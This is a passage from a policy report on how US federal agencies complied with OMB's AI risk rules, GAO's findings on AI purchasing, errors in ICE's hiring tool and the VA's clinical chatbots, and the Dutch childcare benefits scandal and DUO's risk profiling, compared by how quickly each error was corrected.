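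7. Let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. By contrast, Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum set no expiry date for waivers by the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

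The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, as well as later renewals of older ones. Agencies must settle who owns the data, avoid dependence on one supplier and work out early whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses. OMB also told GSA to build a shared online repository where agencies can post what they have learned about buying AI.

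The exemptions differ from rule to rule:

| Rule | Civilian agencies | Pentagon | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inventory of uses | Required | Exempt | Exempt |
| Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Required | Required | Exempt |
| Purchasing rules in M-25-22 | Required | Required | Exempt |
| Any of these rules, for AI in a national security system | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

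The exclusion in the last row covers most of the AI that matters in war, such as targeting software. OMB points out that other policies govern those systems, including the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also has a good reason not to publish a list of targeting tools. But its exemption from the inventory covers ordinary office systems too. If it used AI to screen job applicants, it would have to follow the seven practices, but outsiders couldn't look up the system in a public inventory.

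### What agencies had done by the deadline

The public record was incomplete before the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies may have safeguards they haven't documented, but outsiders can't rely on them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters found when they contacted 28 agencies in April 2026.

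| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
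| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline led the VA and Labor to withdraw or pause uses that fell short. It also gave agencies a reason to relabel uses as not high-impact. FedScoop described only one waiver, but the 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, objected that this is hard to judge when software informs a person who then decides. She thought asking whether the AI is part of the decision at all would be much easier.

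Some relabelling is reasonable, since an office assistant that drafts emails probably doesn't need an appeals process. Other cases are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its update in July, three months late. CBP downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason and erased the tool's safeguard entries. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and then deleted its safeguard entries too.

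The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI uses, so it had nothing to bring into compliance. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general told it in September 2026 to classify its AI uses better and set up an AI governance board. OMB had required major agencies to have such boards by July 2025.

### GAO's study of thirteen purchases

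GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026 as GAO-26-107859, compares military and civilian buyers. GAO examined 13 AI purchases: four each at the Pentagon and DHS, three at the VA and two at GSA. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce. It found six difficulties that all five agencies shared. Because GAO chose the purchases for variety and not at random, the results cannot show how common a problem is across the government.

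| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding technical experts | VA staff buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare bids |
| Securing rights to data | The disaster agency FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners |
| Slow purchasing procedures | The Army's usual plan of five years' development followed by maintenance does not suit AI |
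| Writing requirements and contract terms | The VA's standard security clauses were out of date |
| Testing before and after purchase | Commerce officials said no universal tests for AI exist yet |
| Predicting costs | Officials on an Army AI project said government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure to run it |

FEMA is the clearest case of an agency that got an AI tool sooner but weakened its ability to check whether the tool worked well. It wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials ordered the tool under an existing one. That limited the terms they could add, and they could not require the supplier to test the system after the award.

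In a second FEMA project, staff did notice that a model for assessing damage from aerial pictures had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. Officials also expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not record what they said, and FEMA then kept the supplier for another year. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026, for reasons GAO does not give. Without that record, anyone who buys a similar tool may have to discover the same weakness again.

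VA officials similarly wrote down no lessons after trying and dropping software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, although the VA had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. They sensibly dropped the software in January 2023 because it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost.

Neither the Pentagon's policies nor those of the three civilian agencies required staff to collect such lessons. GAO cited two examples of good practice, one from the Pentagon and one from a civilian agency. The Pentagon's Project Maven began without clear requirements and later added them. Staff on GSA's USAi reused contract terms that had worked before and repeatedly tested several models for reliability, partly to learn whether new versions were worth their often much higher prices.

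GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons and send them to the shared repository. All four agreed, and DHS promised to update its guidance by July 2026. In mid-July, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, and there has been no public sign since that any agency has finished.

### A hiring tool that sorted recruits wrongly

In 2025 ICE had orders to hire 10,000 people by the end of the year, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*. It used an AI tool to find applicants with law enforcement experience, because they needed only four weeks of online training. Other recruits had to take an eight-week in-person course covering immigration law and firearms. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* cites an NBC News report in which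 two officials said the tool put people without police experience into the shorter programme. According to The Daily Beast, the tool classified most of the new applicants as law enforcement officers.

The error apparently occurred because the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", which would have included loan officers, according to Particle.news' *ICE AI Hiring Error Sent Undertrained Recruits Into the Field, Report Says*, a summary of the coverage. ICE identified the mistake in mid-autumn, began checking new recruits by hand and ordered those affected to return for the full course. The officials did not know how many recruits were affected or whether any had made arrests. They said field offices had probably given the recruits more training before deploying them.

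ICE noticed and explained the fault within months and used manual checks as a quick temporary fix. The public heard of the error only in January 2026, when the officials spoke to reporters. The full learning lag is unknown because the coverage does not give the dates when the tool was first used and when the last recruit finished retraining. The DHS inventory does not settle the matter, since it lists an ICE résumé-screening tool that went into use in January 2026 and that ICE had retired by July. Either this was a different tool, or the entry leaves out the months in which the error occurred.

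The lesson does not seem to have spread. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged agencies to use AI to speed up hiring (Robles, 2026, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*). OPM thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). That is defensible if a person reads every application, but ICE's tool only sorted people into two groups, and that was enough to determine how much training they got.

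### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

Thousands of health staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) were using two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Some used them for patient care and medical notes, but TechTarget reports that the VA could not measure how widely. The VA's inspector general began a review on 14 October 2025. On 15 January 2026, before anyone had counted the chatbots' errors, the inspector general warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI (VA OIG, 2026). The teams introducing the chatbots had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

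The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June, 240 days after the review began. It shows how much a tool's classification affects the safeguards applied to it. The VA had classified a more specialised tool for drafting clinical notes as high-impact, which triggered testing and human oversight. It had not given that classification to the two chatbots, which its leaders compared to search engines. The VA's April announcement that it had met OMB's requirements therefore did not cover the chatbots.

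The VA accepted two of the inspector general's three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The VA had no reporting system for AI errors, so it could not have said how many occurred during the review. As an illustration, if staff used the chatbots for 1,000 clinical tasks a day and one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would have been 240 serious errors in that period.

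### Comparing civilian and military learning

Civilian agencies face more outside scrutiny than the Pentagon. Reporters could compare two versions of the DHS inventory and see which safeguard entries had disappeared, but nobody outside the Pentagon can do this with its list of AI uses. Agencies write their own inventories, though, which leaves gaps. ICE used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before its inventory listed the tool as deployed. According to FedScoop, the news site 404 Media revealed ICE's face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, before it appeared in the inventory. The Pentagon also has outside auditors, as GAO's October 2026 report on the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme shows.

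A right of appeal can reveal errors as well as correct them. Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 wrong decisions, half of them against the applicant. If one in ten of those applicants appeals, officials hear of 50 errors, far more than a targeting unit is likely to hear from people it has bombed by mistake. But nobody appeals against an error in their favour. ICE recruits who were wrongly given a shorter course had little reason to complain, and the people they might later arrest did not know about it. Appeals also depend on officials being willing to believe them. Dutch families were accused of benefit fraud after a computer scored them as risks, and it took them years to find officials who would believe them.

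Feedback can be slower in civilian work than in military work. A drone crew sees a miss on video within seconds, but a doctor who reads an AI summary that omits a drug allergy may not notice anything wrong until the patient reacts, and may never connect the reaction with the summary. Research agencies are better placed to get quick feedback. According to Will, an official from the National Institutes of Health who spoke at the same event as Rojas said AI had helped his institute reach the point of failure within days instead of months, and that the institute could tolerate a good deal of risk.

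Civilian errors are usually less severe than military ones and easier to reverse. An agency can repay a benefit or retrain a recruit, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Some civilian errors can still injure or kill, since the VA treats sick people and ICE officers carry guns. In peacetime, an agency can also suspend a faulty tool while it investigates, without exposing anyone to attack. But it then needs enough staff to do the work by hand, and agencies such as Rojas's are adopting AI because they no longer have enough.

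## The Dutch benefits scandal and how long correction took

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to select benefit applications for staff to check. The staff applied recovery rules so strict that a missing signature could force a family to repay a whole year's childcare benefits. Neither war nor military secrecy hindered correction, and families could object and go to court. Officials had recorded concerns about the rules by 2013, but the government did not change them until December 2019, and it was still compensating families in 2026.

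### How the model chose applications

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents on the lowest incomes generally get the most. They receive the money in advance and have to pay a contribution of their own. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the finance ministry explained the monthly process:

1. The benefits department's computer system prepared draft decisions on childcare and rent benefits.
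2. The model, trained on thousands of applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, gave each draft a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained errors.
3. The drafts with the highest scores went to staff, who took as many as they had time for.
4. Staff held up the payment, or any increase the family had asked for, while they checked the application. If something looked wrong, they asked for documents.

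The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. A high score meant the application was likely to contain a mistake, whether honest or deliberate.

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare, they included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, income, benefit debts, whether the parent was single, the number of children, and whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff included citizenship partly because a Bulgarian gang had been claiming benefits with false addresses, and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from non-citizens. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, but never enough to trigger a check by itself.

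The employees who checked an application did not know its score or why the model had selected it. They therefore could not defer to the score, but they also could not tell the family what looked suspicious and had little chance of noticing that the model was selecting badly. Their decisions became new training examples. Because they treated small shortcomings as errors, the model learned to look for families with such shortcomings. Over the years the department added some randomly chosen applications, which should have weakened this feedback loop.

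### What turned a mistake into ruin

The parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020) describes the department's "all-or-nothing" approach to parents it suspected. Parents who had not paid their full contribution, or who lacked a document, had to return the entire year's benefit, although most had already spent it on childcare. For example, a family that received €12,000 and underpaid its own share by €200 would owe €12,000.

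The law did not explicitly require this. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the department to assess each case individually and thought it could reclaim money in proportion to the shortfall. Officials chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause because the government feared that exceptions would slow mass processing.

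Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan they could afford, but officials refused one to anyone they accused of "intent or gross negligence". These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €500 a month on a €12,000 debt, and the authority could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. It applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later sample suggested that 94% of the labels were unjustified by current standards, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded or explained the reason.

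Fraud investigators also targeted childcare providers, and the department then stopped benefits for all the parents who used them, without first examining each family. Senior officials spoke of 80% guilty and 20% innocent, but had no data behind those figures. They also had a financial reason to stay strict. After the Bulgarian fraud became public in 2013, the department received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn it back every year by reducing undue payments. Managers worked to this target until 2019.

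These practices could ruin a family that the model had never selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, gives the best evidence on how much of the harm came from the model. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. But when the agency compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks, it found no sign that staff had handled the model's selections more harshly. Staff sent reminders to 71 of the 221 childcare applicants in the model's group who had not fully answered a request for documents, but to only 14 of 197 such applicants in the other group.

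The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 (7%) were also officially recognised victims of the scandal. The study is limited because agency employees examined the files, although two outside professors reviewed the method. The employees also did not check whether the model had picked the right people, and the comparison group for rent benefits turned out to be unsuitable.

The model did influence who faced the strict rules. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) compared about 79,000 people whom staff had checked with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. Income explains part of this, since people on low incomes receive higher benefits. The model directed more of the checks at people who could least afford a penalty,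 although lawmakers and officials were responsible for how severe the penalties were.

### Seven years from first use to shutdown

The dates below come mainly from the parliamentary inquiry and the Ministerie van Financiën.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | The department starts using the model |
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the citizenship indicator |
| August 2013 | Officials at the social affairs ministry call full repayment a very heavy penalty for parents who did not know the rules |
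| March 2017 | An internal legal adviser recommends compensating one group of parents, and managers decline |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families in that group |
| October 2018 | The citizenship indicator disappears from the childcare model |
| June 2019 | After questions from journalists, the responsible minister accepts that the group deserves compensation |
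| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons its support for the all-or-nothing approach |
| November 2019 | The department stops running the model |
| December 2019 | Repayment in proportion to the error becomes the rule |
| July 2020 | Managers end the model permanently, and the data-protection authority condemns its use of nationality |
| December 2020 | The parliamentary inquiry reports |
| January 2021 | The whole government resigns |
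| November 2021 | The data-protection authority fines the finance minister |

The learning lag for the recovery rule was at least six years and four months, counted from the officials' warning in August 2013. The lag for the model was about seven years, counted from the deputy ombudsman's doubts. After the department told him how the indicator worked, he replied that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be discriminatory in effect. Nobody appears to have followed up by measuring the effect.

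When staff retrained the model, they dropped the citizenship indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors in childcare applications. They kept another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, which showed how long someone had been in the country. The ministry did not tell parliament about this indicator's link to nationality until April 2022. Managers stopped running the model, also for practical reasons, when they needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints.

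The department had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money saved, but it did not seriously consider whom the model was selecting until late 2019.

False answers delayed the outside watchdogs. The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax authority about nationality in 2017 after a tip-off, according to its *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department corrected this in April 2019, 21 months later. The data-protection authority found the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) set fines totalling €2.75 million for the indicator, for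 storing second nationalities and for using nationality in fraud investigations.

The government misinformed parliament too. Less than a month after the ombudsman's report, it told members that there was no sign of parents suffering unnecessary harm, an answer the responsible minister later called idiotic. His successor treated the ombudsman's findings as an isolated case until 2019, so a correction for one group did not reach the others.

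Objections provided little warning. People whom the model had selected filed 3,700 of them. Even if all of these were against decisions to cut or stop a benefit, only about 7% of such decisions led to an objection. The department handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the original decision.

### Compensation in 2026

In January 2021 the government responded to the inquiry with a flat-rate payment scheme, set out in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 the recovery organisation had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, and victims had received €40,400 on average after the full assessment.

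Parents with larger losses can claim more. According to a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government had simplified these claims on a committee's advice, using standard amounts for most claims and individual calculations for complicated ones. Another 286 parents applied in April and May 2026, after the deadline.

The government expected to spend about €11.3 billion on the whole operation, according to answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). That is roughly 450 times the €25 million that the department had to earn back each year.

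### A second agency with the same kind of fault

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used an algorithmic risk profile to choose students for checks, which could include a home visit. Computable reports that DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly based on the algorithm's scores, and never evaluated how the algorithm worked.

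Journalists from NOS op 3 and Investico revealed the problem in June 2023. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer that DUO had been ordered to stop using the profile immediately. In March 2024, after an investigation by the accountants PwC, he concluded that the checks had discriminated indirectly and apologised. Although the profile did not use nationality or ethnicity, students from neighbourhoods with many residents from migrant backgrounds had probably faced more checks than even the profile would justify, which suggests that later choices in the process added to the imbalance. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) reports that vocational students were also more likely to receive a high-risk label.

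In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from these checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the information unlawfully. It set aside €61 million. DUO began repayments in September 2025.

DUO therefore kept using its profile for two and a half years after the parliamentary inquiry into the benefits scandal. One likely reason is that the government drew too narrow a lesson. By late 2021 it was searching its agencies for risk models that used nationality, and that search could miss a profile that contained no such data. Checking who was selected would have been more likely to expose the problem. Also, only a few people knew how DUO's profile worked until 2023.

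The government's response improved in some ways. It stopped DUO's profile immediately and offered repayment to everyone affected, whereas in 2017 it had expected parents to file individual claims for damages. But the first DUO repayments came 27 months after the press reports, hardly faster than in the benefits scandal, where the first group of parents received compensation 28 months after the ombudsman's report. DUO's repayments do cover far more people than that first group, which had only 287 parents.

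The Netherlands also opened a national public algorithm register in December 2022, after several public bodies had begun trying one out by November 2021. Like the American inventories, it lets outsiders see which systems an agency says it uses. An entry listing Dutch citizenship as an indicator would have alarmed many readers in 2013, but DUO's profile would have looked harmless without figures on which students it selected.

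As a different remedy, the benefits department began testing a new selection method on 500 rent-benefit applications in September 2021. The method used fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Staff could see why it had picked an application and tell the applicant.

### Who broke the silence

Childcare businesses dealt with many families, so they could recognise a pattern that a single family could not see from its own case. Nextens reports that a childminder agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefits. Almost all of those parents were of foreign origin.

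Questions from reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then led the tax authority to re-examine its evidence in 2019. Members of parliament forced a pause in debt collection that November and later obtained more than seventy documents about the model. In the courts, the Council of State condemned how the department had stopped benefits for the group in the ombudsman's report, but families kept losing cases about the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

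People harmed by a foreign military can also turn to journalists, and groups such as Airwars can compare many cases, as the nursery did. But these victims cannot vote in the country that attacked them, so its legislators have less reason to take up their complaints. American lawmakers did, however, demand the findings on the Minab school strike. No ombudsman handles the victims' cases, and American law generally bars lawsuits over combat operations. Claims for compensation usually go to the armed forces that caused the harm. Barakat, the Syrian farm worker, had to bring his claim to the American military, which rejected it. A UN mission can investigate but cannot compel a government to hand over its files.
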